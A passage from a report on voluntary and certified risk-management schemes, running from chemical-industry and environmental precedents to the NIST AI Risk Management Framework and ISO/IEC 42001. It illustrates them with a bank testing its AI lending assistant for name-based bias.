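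*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined over 3,000 facilities and found larger emissions reductions at certified ones. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, again concluded that members pollute less and comply better on average, although the certificate's reputation is worth more in some countries and policy settings than in others. Other researchers have found no link between certification and lower emissions, so the evidence that certification improves legal compliance is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it reduces emissions.

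### When companies keep their promises

Potoski and Prakash suspect that audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but say they have no direct evidence for the mechanism. The later studies of certification in the chemical industry make that explanation harder to accept, particularly since Responsible Care members could use an audit that combined the two schemes. Research on self-policing supports another explanation, that government inspectors matter more than private auditors.

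The EPA reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act to study which facilities kept that promise. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep it.

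The result about threats can be reconciled with the club theory, in which sanctions keep members honest, if threatening one company has a different effect from steadily inspecting a whole industry. A company under immediate threat may promise whatever will end it, whereas a company that expects inspectors every year has a reason to keep its systems working. This is an interpretation, and Short and Toffel themselves emphasize whether enforcement supports or undermines a company's willingness to do the right thing.

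*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a related working paper by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to self-police had fewer abnormal events that released toxic substances, and received less scrutiny from regulators. But it found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records. A promise to self-regulate was therefore a useful signal from companies that already behaved well. Regulators learned little from it about the companies they had most reason to worry about, so it would be a mistake to relax inspections for every company that signs.

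### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The closest precedent for the NIST AI RMF is NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to work with industry on a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. NIST published the first version a year later. It grouped security work under five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and NIST added a sixth, govern, in 2024. An organisation describes its current security in one profile and its target in another, then works to close the gap. NIST doesn't certify organisations that use the framework or enrol them as members.

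In May 2017, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework to manage their cyber risk, though it remained voluntary for most private companies. The order covered all these agencies at once, which left no comparable group of agencies without the framework to show what difference it made.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has asked several times whether the framework improved security in the private sector. In February 2020, it reported that none of the agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had collected and reported information on sector-wide improvements. Officials and companies told the GAO that they had no precise measures of improvement and no central way to share information, and that it was hard to collect data on a voluntary framework. Some of the organisations it interviewed described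 benefits, but they were assessing their own progress.

Two years later, the GAO found that the responsible agencies had determined how widely organisations used the framework in 3 of the 16 sectors. They had taken first steps towards doing so in 4 more and none in the other 9. They had identified improvements, or begun to look for them, in 5 sectors. The most concrete figure came from the EPA, which found about 32% more use of the framework's recommended controls among 146 water utilities that had asked for and received a technical assessment.

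This is evidence of changed practice, which most voluntary frameworks lack. But the utilities had volunteered for help, so they were probably keener than others, and the assessment itself may have prompted the changes. The figure also doesn't show whether attackers got into fewer systems. Eight years after NIST published the framework, the government still didn't know how many organisations used it in most of the sectors it was written for.

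State legislators meanwhile gave companies a legal reason to adopt it. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, created a safe harbour, a provision that shields a company from liability if it meets a stated condition. Suppose thieves steal customer records from an Ohio retailer, and the customers sue, claiming poor security caused the breach. The retailer has a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 standards on information security, and followed it. The requirements depend on the company's size and resources and on the sensitivity of the data. When a framework is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

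The retailer has to prove its conformity in court, so a policy that nobody followed should not protect it. The defence covers tort claims, which are civil claims for harm, but not claims for breach of contract. Utah created a similar defence in 2021, and Connecticut protected companies from punitive damages only. Lawmakers have since applied the idea to AI.

In club terms, Ohio replaced reputation with a benefit that doesn't depend on what customers think. It also delayed the check until after harm occurs, when a court examines the company's programme. Companies don't have to register or report that they follow a framework before a lawsuit, so the law's effect is difficult to study. Researchers could compare breaches in Ohio with those in neighbouring states, but companies with better security also detect more breaches, so a rise in reported breaches could mean that the law was succeeding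 or failing.

### Which conditions mattered, and whether AI meets them

| Scheme | Who checks | What a shirking company risks | Best evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The member itself | Expulsion, in theory | Fewer accidents, but no fall in emissions |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate and membership | No detectable further change |
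| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | Loss of certificate | Better legal compliance; mixed results on emissions |
| Self-policing under EPA policy | The facility, with inspectors in the background | Legal penalties | Fewer toxic releases at facilities with clean records |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Usually only the organisation itself | Little, unless a law or contract requires use | More recommended controls at some water utilities |

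In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King later gave his own list of what effective schemes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The list is reasonable, but some parts have better evidence than others. Impartial evaluation has the weakest support as a remedy on its own, given what happened after 2005.

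Government oversight has better support. The favourable results for ISO 14001 and for self-policing both come from facilities that inspectors were already visiting under the Clean Air Act. Potoski and Prakash explicitly don't claim that ISO 14001 would work if mandatory rules were weaker. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe other ways that governments apply pressure. In a Mexican programme, firms can delay inspections and possible fines by getting certified as clean, and regulators in Japan and Europe use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary schemes. By this standard, the bank with the lending assistant is in a better position than the vendor and the model company, because examiners already visit the bank, while its suppliers may have no inspector at all.

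The accident results suggest a second condition, that companies bear much of the harm themselves. If the lending assistant crashes for a day or leaks the bank's own data, the bank suffers, so it will probably welcome voluntary advice on preventing these failures. Wrongly refused loans are more like emissions, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company, in this case the applicants. An AI framework could therefore make systems more reliable but do little about unfair decisions, and asking companies whether the framework had helped them would not reveal this difference.

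Outsiders also need data to judge whether a voluntary scheme works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of errors by product and company, and an error rate is harder to define than the amount of benzene a plant emits. Without such records, schemes tend to be adopted for years while people learn very little about what they achieved, as happened with the cybersecurity framework.

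The most encouraging precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the sociologist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His case study had no comparison group, so it can't establish how much the institute contributed. Rees attributed the success partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a plant to shut down.

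It also helped that there were few nuclear operators and that regulation limited competition between them. The most capable AI models also come from only a few developers, which should make it easier for them to watch one another and agree on rules. But these developers compete hard for customers, staff and investment, so they are more tempted to free-ride than regulated electricity companies were in the 1980s.

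## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In 2020, the US Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce a risk framework for AI. NIST held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, it has no members, certificates or inspectors. Older schemes suggest that this design is poorly suited to changing companies that don't want to change, but it could still spread common terms and a common list of tasks.

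### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be for individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. This definition is much broader than the Federal Reserve's definition of model risk. A wrongful refusal counts as a harm under it even if the refusal never costs the bank anything.

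The main part of the framework is a list of outcomes, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts into four functions. These functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What an organisation does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policy, assigns duties and decides how much risk it will accept |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes the system, its purpose, its components and the people it could affect |
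| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides which risks to treat first, treats them and responds to incidents |

Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome. Measure 2.11, for example, describes an organisation that has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The Core doesn't specify which groups to compare, how to compare them, or how large a difference is too large. The accompanying Playbook has suggestions, which are also voluntary.

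NIST says the steps are not a checklist and have no fixed order. Govern applies throughout, and most organisations would begin with Map once they have basic policies and duties in place. They may use only the categories and subcategories that suit their needs and resources.

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system is valid and reliable, meaning it does its job correctly and keeps doing so. It is safe, and it can withstand attacks and recover from failures. The people responsible for it are open about it and accountable for it. Others can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. It also protects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. If the lending assistant misreads payslips, it isn't trustworthy, even with excellent privacy controls.

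These characteristics can conflict. For example, the bank would like to know each applicant's ethnicity to check whether the assistant treats ethnic groups equally. But applicants may reasonably not want to give it, and Regulation B generally forbids US lenders from asking for it on ordinary consumer loans. NIST expects measurements to inform such trade-offs but leaves the decision to the organisation.

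### Taking one risk through the functions

Suppose the bank worries that the assistant recommends refusal more often when an applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic background. The name shouldn't matter, but a language model may have learned associations with names from its training data.

Under Govern, the bank documents the equal credit law that applies (Govern 1.1) and decides who does what (Govern 2.1). A senior executive takes responsibility for the decision to use the assistant (Govern 2.3). The bank also sets its tolerance in advance. It will stop using recommendations if names make a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

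Under Map, the bank writes down what the assistant is for, who uses it and how officers should oversee it. It lists the components it knows about, including the outside model and the vendor's system prompt. It also estimates the likelihood and size of the harm. If the bank's records show that officers follow 95% of recommendations, human review offers applicants little protection, and any bias in the recommendations will mostly carry over into the decisions. NIST intends this work to support an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

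Measure 1.3 calls for testers who did not build the system, so the bank gives the job to its model risk team. The team runs each of 1,000 past applications twice, once with a name common in the majority group and once with a name common in a minority group, and changes nothing else.

The assistant makes the same recommendation both times in 968 cases. In 24 cases it recommends approval with the majority name and refusal with the minority one, and in 8 it does the reverse. Some of these changes are probably noise, because language models can give different answers to the same question, but noise should go in both directions about equally. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100 such tests. The net difference is 16 per 1,000. If 5,000 applicants a year have names like those in the test, that would be about 80 extra recommendations to refuse.

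Under Manage, the bank compares this result with its tolerance and stops using the assistant's recommendations, but still lets it write summaries. The bank could then remove names from the files and test again. This might not be enough, since an address or the name of a school can carry the same information. The bank also asks the vendor to fix the problem.

The sequence is close to ISO 31000, but it also gives the bank prompts about biased outputs, independent testers, outside components and monitoring after release. These prompts are an advantage over a general standard, particularly for a risk manager who has never thought about AI or a company writing its first AI policy.

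The framework is much less useful for deciding when a system is good enough. NIST writes that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to meet its objectives. In the lending case, the bank sets the tolerance but the applicants bear most of the risk. Another bank could run the same test, decide that 16 in 1,000 was acceptable, and still have followed every step, although it might be breaking the law. NIST acknowledges that where nobody can settle how much risk is tolerable, a risk framework may not yet be usable.

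### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the first version of the framework two months after ChatGPT became available, and wrote it for all kinds of AI. NIST added a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and lists just over 200 suggested actions under the subcategories of the Core.

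| Risk in the profile | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge that helps people make such weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data, including data that a model infers |
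| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, distrusting it without reason, or becoming attached to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Help for attackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
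| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside components that customers can't trace or that nobody vetted properly |

Some of the risks are harms, such as abusive images, while others are causes or conditions that could lead to many harms, such as over-reliance or an untraceable component. A single failure can therefore fall into several categories. If a model update leads the bank's assistant to invent a reason for refusing a loan, and an officer copies it without checking, the failure involves confabulation, human-AI configuration and value chain risk. This overlap is harmless in a list of things to consider, but would make incidents harder to count by category.

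Most of the listed risks matter to the bank, though weapons and abusive images matter far more to the model company. The list can help the three companies decide who should deal with which risk, but the profile doesn't assign risks to particular companies.

The value chain entry addresses suppliers more directly than any other part of the framework or its official profiles. NIST's concerns include improperly obtained data, poor vetting of suppliers, and anything that makes a system less transparent to people downstream. Its suggestions include contract clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes, and incident plans for outside models. If the vendor accepted such a clause, the bank could examine how the vendor tested for bias. The vendor would need a similar clause with the model company, and a small vendor may have little power to obtain one.

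### How the framework treats suppliers

Six of the 72 subcategories are mainly about third parties, with two each under Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3. Under Govern 6.1, an organisation has policies that "address AI risks associated with third-party entities", such as the risk of infringing their intellectual property. Govern 6.2 adds "contingency processes" for failures in third-party data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. NIST matches both to the same two ISO/IEC 42001 controls, one on allocating responsibilities and one on suppliers.

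Map 4.1 covers the technical and legal risks of a system's components. Under Map 4.2, an organisation identifies and documents "internal risk controls for components of the AI system, including third-party AI technologies". Manage 3 covers monitoring outside resources once a system is in use, including any pre-trained model it depends on. NIST also suggests in the Playbook that formal risk policies should include third-party systems.

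Sheh and Geappen see the framework as mainly a tool for one organisation and one system. They also object that it mentions supply chains only in passing, within the Govern function. That objection is too strong, because Map and Manage each have a category on third parties. NIST also warns that a developer may measure risk differently from the company that deploys its system, and may not disclose its method. The deployer, in turn, may not notice that its own use of the system creates risks the developer never considered. NIST concludes that all the parties share responsibility for a trustworthy system.

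However, Sheh and Geappen are mostly right that the framework focuses on a single organisation. These six provisions concern what an organisation does internally about its suppliers. The bank can satisfy Govern 6.1 with a policy of asking vendors for bias tests, and the vendor can satisfy Map 4.2 by documenting its own controls for the model it buys. Neither provision specifies what the model company must reveal, when it must announce an update, or what form the information should take.

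Some provisions do cover disclosure by suppliers. Manage 1.4 calls for a developer to document the remaining risks to those who acquire its system, and Manage 4.3 covers telling affected people and organisations about incidents. A model company that took both seriously would give the vendor much of what it needs. But the company decides how much detail to include, and may leave out subcategories it doesn't want to apply. The framework gives suppliers little reason to answer the questions it helps customers work out.

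A profile could add more detail. Sheh and Geappen point to Barrett and colleagues' (2025) profile for general-purpose models, which puts more emphasis on the supply chain. Sheh and Geappen also propose a simple inventory that divides the chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and records who creates, hosts and uses each. The bank might discover, for instance, that a cloud provider hosts the model and that the bank's own contract with the vendor covers only the software, so it would know whom to ask about an outage.

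Companies could use some technical formats to pass on part of the answer. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing the components of software, now have fields for a model's training datasets, origin and licence. Sheh and Geappen note that performance and intended use are not the main focus of these formats, so the bank would still need to get bias test results elsewhere. The most likely source is a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs.

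### A framework under revision

NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, but the White House prompted an earlier revision. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In late 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress, so version 1.0 remained in use.

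The affected wording includes Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and Map 1.2, which includes demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, may also be at risk, although it doesn't mention climate. The information integrity risk in the 2024 profile deals directly with misinformation, but the White House named only the framework, and it isn't clear what NIST will do with its companion documents.

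Fairness and bias aren't on the list, so the bank's name test could stay under Measure 2.11. Removing Govern 3 would still change the work around the test. NIST favors diverse teams because, it says, they bring out problems and unstated assumptions, and a team that has never thought about names may never run the test. The bank's duties under equal credit law don't depend on NIST.

In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page listed a State Department profile on AI and human rights, but the 2026 version of the page no longer does.

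The flexibility that makes voluntary frameworks attractive also lets a new administration quickly change them for political reasons, as these events show. Such changes matter to anyone who has written the framework into a contract or, as in Texas, a state law. NIST numbers its versions, so a bank can specify version 1.0 in its contracts, but vendors with customers in several countries may eventually have to track more than one version.

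In April 2026, with the revision under way, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile for critical infrastructure, which includes banking. The profile could therefore eventually apply to the bank.

The project's aims are unusually relevant to the supply chain. NIST wants to reconcile definitions across AI, infrastructure and related fields, help operators communicate their requirements in a form developers can act on, and make the chain more visible. In one of the note's examples, a diagnostic assistant uses an AI bill of materials, a list of its components, to give recommendations that an auditor can trace. The note has no draft provisions yet, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the project as a concept note.

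NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which it discussed with outsiders at a January 2026 workshop. According to the National Law Review, the profile combines the Cybersecurity Framework with the AI RMF. The National Law Review also says companies need to check third-party tools because more and more of them contain AI.

In November 2026, almost four years after the framework came out, NIST published a report on a workshop where more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists work still to be done on sharing information about incidents and on clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The three companies in the lending example would need both shared information and clear responsibilities if the assistant failed.

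The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term, and NIST is now updating its communications to use it. US agencies use it for everything they previously called artificial intelligence, including a simple credit score, whereas researchers usually mean AI far more capable than any human. The change is unfortunate for a framework whose main promise is a common vocabulary, because a European customer could easily misunderstand a US vendor's "SI risk policy".

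In late 2026, the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, issued a framework for examiners reviewing how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. It is more applicable to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance on model risk had left out, so examiners now have a framework that fits the lending assistant.

The OCC sorts 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Vendor risk is one of the components, and there is a lexicon. Much of the content would be familiar to a bank that had worked through NIST's four functions, but the bank will have to match the OCC's headings to NIST's. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. This is compatible with NIST's approach, since a bank can document its tolerance for AI errors in its ordinary credit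 and compliance policies.

### What is known about its use

NIST has no register of organisations that follow the framework. Counting them would be difficult even with a good survey, because users can choose which parts to apply. A company that adopted five of the 72 subcategories and one that adopted all of them could both truthfully say they use the framework. A useful survey would have to cover which subcategories a company applies, to which systems, and what it changed as a result.

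The clearest public evidence that the framework is used comes from people who write other frameworks. The US Treasury adapted it for financial firms, and Sheh and Geappen describe an Australian voluntary standard that aligns with it and with ISO/IEC 42001. NIST has made Japanese and Arabic translations available and collects examples of how organisations use the framework. These examples suggest that the framework's vocabulary has spread well beyond NIST, which has some value for companies that trade across borders. They provide little evidence about practice, since a government can borrow the four functions without any developer testing its models differently.

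Organizations that know about the framework don't always adopt it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) cite a 2025 article by Kolo on mid-sized enterprises for this gap. They argue that if the gap were due only to a lack of awareness or training, it should be easier to close. They suspect that the framework depends on things it can't create, above all people with the authority to act on what it reveals.

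### A simulated test in consumer lending

Simons and Broniatowski tested this idea in a setting close to the lending example, using language models instead of real employees. One simulated lender had a conventional machine learning model that scores loan risk. Another had a language-model assistant that helps the people who decide on loans.

They gave the framework to GPT-5.5, a language model, and had it respond as a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the owner of the system. Each role faced one of three problems: the lender had made a borderline refusal with a weak justification, its lending showed an apparent disparity for a protected group, or staff had begun to rely on the system too much and in unintended ways. They collected five responses for each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three problems, for a total of 120.

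A language model then scored every response in a separate step, using a fixed rubric and instructions not to reward polish or fluent use of the framework's terms. Under the rubric, a response had "governance value" if the work it described would help the organisation see a problem, assign responsibility, make a decision or correct something. To get credit for risk reduction, it also had to describe a concrete way this would make harm less likely or less serious.

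All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks, and identifying who was responsible for what. They differed in the later steps.

| Simulated role | Responses with governance value |
| --- | --- |
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski explain this by executives' power to pause a system, pay for repairs or accept a remaining risk, and don't take it as evidence that executives reason better. System owners are closer to daily use and may notice a problem first, but they can often do little more than record and report it. At the bank, a junior analyst might discover that names affect the recommendations but have no power to switch them off.

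Governance value appeared about as often in responses for the scoring model (27 of 60) as in those for the assistant (30 of 60). Risk reduction appeared more often for the scoring model (17 of 60) than for the assistant (5 of 60).

The scorer also judged whether the framework fitted the system. It fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses, but the assistant in only 33. A scoring model has thresholds, error rates and override records that a manager can monitor and change. Much of an assistant's risk comes from how people use it, for instance when its summary draws an officer's attention to one awkward fact and away from others. Nineteen responses about the assistant had governance value but lacked a full fit, and none of them got credit for reducing risk.

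Of the three problems, apparent discrimination led to governance value most often, in 28 of 40 responses, probably because lenders already have legal and compliance procedures for it. Over-reliance on the assistant was the hardest to fix. Of the 20 responses to that problem, 7 had governance value and none got full credit for reducing risk.

A language model played every role in the experiment, and another round of model output supplied every score. No real lenders took part, so the experiment tests the framework's text and how a model interprets it. The paper's very small p-values indicate that the pattern is consistent across the model's responses, but they don't measure how much real banks differ from one another.

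The scoring also builds in part of the result. To score well on the measure behind governance value, a response had to connect the work to someone with the authority to act. A simulated top executive has that authority from the start, so it is not surprising that executives did best, although the size of the gap is still informative. In the rubric, risk reduction is a further step after governance value, so the finding that one never appeared without the other follows almost by definition.

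The comparison between the two systems is more interesting, because nothing in the rubric required the assistant to do worse. But the scorer knew which system each response was about and may have shared the common belief that language models are harder to govern. The experiment also had no responses written without the framework, so it can't measure how much the framework helped for either system.

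All four roles also belong to a single bank, so the simulation has no vendor or model company that might withhold test results or update a model without notice. Adding those roles would be an easy way to examine the objection about supply chains, and would make the test harder because the bank's top executive has no authority over another company's engineers.

Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST link each activity in its Playbook to the decision it should improve, the person who can make that decision, and the corrections available to them. For the test of names, an entry might specify that the model risk team reports the result to the head of lending, who can turn off recommendations the same day. The change seems sensible whether or not the simulation is accurate, because it would also give an auditor something to check. They propose next repeating the exercise with human participants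 or real teams, and comparing organisations that started with strong governance to those that started with weak governance.

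## ISO/IEC 42001 and the differences in terms between frameworks

A company can pay an outside auditor to check how it manages AI and certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the NIST AI RMF requires no outside check. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. The scope statement in ISO's *Information technology* (2023) covers organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI, so the model company, the vendor and the bank could each get a certificate. How much the three certificates helped the bank would depend on what the auditors checked and whether the three companies used the terms in their documents in the same way.

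### Clauses and controls

The first three clauses are background, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements* explains. The vendor of the lending assistant might meet them like this:

| Clause | Subject | What the vendor might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Context | Decide which products the system covers and what role the vendor has in each |
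| 5 | Leadership | Have its chief executive approve an AI policy and assign duties |
| 6 | Planning | Assess the assistant's risks and its effects on applicants, then choose controls |
| 7 | Support | Train staff, give them the tools they need and keep records |
| 8 | Operation | Carry out the plan and repeat the assessments after important changes |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and report to management |
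| 10 | Improvement | Correct failures and their causes |

Clause 6 calls for a risk assessment and an impact assessment, which covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. The impact assessment partly corrects a weakness of ISO 31000, which measures risk only against an organisation's own objectives. A certified vendor has to consider the applicants, but it can still decide that the harm to them is acceptable.

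Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, covering areas such as data, the system life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers. Mohandas, in a blog post for an association of women in cybersecurity, notes that companies don't have to adopt every control. They must write a Statement of Applicability that justifies including or leaving out each one. A vendor that never trains a model might leave out some controls on training data. The lending vendor would find that harder to justify, because it fine-tuned its model on lending data.

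Annex B has guidance on each control, numbered to match, so B.10.3 covers control A.10.3, on suppliers. According to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, a company may follow this guidance, change it or ignore it. Two certified vendors can therefore have quite different controls. The standard also doesn't set a maximum error rate for either of them.

### What an auditor certifies

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, for example, it named Schellman as the certification body and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as Schellman's accreditor.

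AI CERTs, which sells AI training, describes a two-stage audit like the one for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. In such audits, the auditor first checks whether the company's documents are complete and then whether its staff follow them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems and is meant to support their competence and consistency (ISO, 2025). Amazon Web Services (AWS) was certified in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, so their first audits took place before these requirements were final. A certificate from 2024 may therefore have involved different scrutiny from one issued in 2026, though this is no reason to think the earlier audits were poor.

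A certificate can also have a narrow scope. The one AWS announced covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Microsoft got one for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The AWS certificate would be relevant if the lending vendor used Textract to read payslips, but the bank would learn almost nothing from it about an AWS service outside its scope.

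Even within its scope, the certificate applies only to the company's process. CEPA, a policy research centre, points out that certification doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, meaning the auditor found no departures from the standard in how AWS manages the four services. That result doesn't show how often Textract misreads a payslip.

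### How a vendor answers a bank with it

Suppliers already use the certificate to answer customers' questions. Customers increasingly ask their AI providers how they manage AI risk, and Ontra, which sells software to private investment firms, presents the certificate as an independently audited answer. 365agents, which sells AI voice agents, says in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that it offers customers the certificate, the name of the certification body, the scope statement, and a table that matches its internal processes to the 38 controls.

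Suppose the lending vendor sends the bank the same package. It would answer some of the bank's questions much better than others.

| What the bank wants to know | What the package shows | What the bank still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the certificate cover the lending assistant? | The scope statement names the products | Nothing, if the assistant is on the list |
| Does anybody senior answer for AI risk? | An auditor checked that the vendor had assigned duties | The person's name |
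| Has the vendor considered harm to applicants? | The vendor has a process for assessing impacts | The assessment itself |
| Does an applicant's name affect the recommendation? | Nothing | Test results for the current version |
| When did the underlying model last change? | The vendor has a process for dealing with suppliers | The date, and a contract clause on future notices |

The package saves the bank real work on the management questions, but the bank would be wrong to treat a "yes" in the first three rows as an answer to the last two.

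Microsoft tells customers that they can speed up their own compliance by "inheriting governance controls" from its certified services. A vendor can reasonably rely on Microsoft's controls for things Microsoft does, such as restricting access to its servers. But the vendor can't inherit controls over work that only it does, such as fine-tuning a model or writing a system prompt. Fine-tuning can remove a property that the model's maker tested for, and Microsoft's auditor never saw the vendor's system prompt.

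### How many companies have one

ISO doesn't keep an official consolidated count of these certificates. NovelVista, a firm that sells training in the standard, cites industry compilations that put the number of certified organisations at about 350 in mid-2026. This figure is not very reliable. It may be too high because NovelVista benefits if the standard looks important, or too low because the compilers may have missed companies that didn't announce their certification.

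By comparison, companies held 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in ISO's 2024 survey, according to a summary by GlobalSTD (2025). The summary covered 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Even if the true number of AI certificates were several times higher than 350, certification would still be rare among companies that sell or use AI.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is much more common among the companies that supply models. CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. A small vendor that buys a model from one of them will probably have a certified supplier, even if the vendor itself isn't certified. CEPA expects the cost of consultants and auditors to be a bigger problem for small vendors than for large companies.

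Firms that sell certification also publish statistics about the need for it. Schellman (2026) commissioned a survey of 525 US professionals at companies with at least 500 employees. Of these, 74% believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, and 27% described its AI governance as fully mature. In its headline, Schellman claimed that only 27% "actually are" ready for an audit, which doesn't follow, because a company can pass an audit with a programme that it considers immature. No auditor tested the answers.

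Only 57% of respondents to the survey said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% of respondents believed they could pass an audit without one. Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have an AI policy. Many people who are confident about audits may therefore not know what auditors look for.

These figures don't measure whether certification changes anything. A study like Potoski and Prakash's on ISO 14001 could, but large AI companies received their first certificates only in late 2024. For now, the research on ISO 14001 and Responsible Care is a reasonable guide, and it suggests that expectations should be modest.

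### Definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 relies for its terms on ISO/IEC 22989, which ISO published in 2022 to define basic AI concepts and vocabulary. If everyone used it, the bank could compare documents from different companies without translating their terms, but the main frameworks define even "risk" differently.

| Source | What "risk" means | Can a risk be good? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 22989 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | Yes |
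| ISO/IEC 42001 | The effect of uncertainty | Yes |
| NIST AI RMF | How likely an event is, combined with how large its consequences are | Yes, though the framework mostly concerns harm |
| EU AI Act | The probability of harm, combined with its severity | No |

NIST has also used more than one definition of risk. Sheh and Geappen quote a 2018 NIST text that defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens "an entity". That definition suits cybersecurity, where the entity at risk is usually the organisation that owns the computers, but in the lending case the people at risk are mostly outside the organisation.

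The difference can affect a decision. Suppose an update to the assistant cuts the average wait for a loan decision from three days to one, but raises wrongful refusals from 5 to 8 per 1,000 applications. Under ISO's definition, the vendor can enter both changes in its risk register, because both affect its objectives. If it then weighs the faster decisions against the extra refusals, it might honestly rate the update's overall risk as low. Under the AI Act's definition, the faster decisions aren't part of the risk, and the update has made wrongful refusals 60% more likely. An official who read "low" in the vendor's register would mistake it for a rating of harm to applicants.

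"High-risk" causes more trouble because it can decide whether a duty applies. Under the NIST AI RMF, organisations plan for failures in outside systems that they consider high-risk. In the EU, legislators listed the high-risk uses in advance. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. The lending assistant would therefore almost certainly be high-risk in the EU, however well it performed. A vendor could correctly tell a US bank that the assistant isn't high-risk and an Irish bank that it is.

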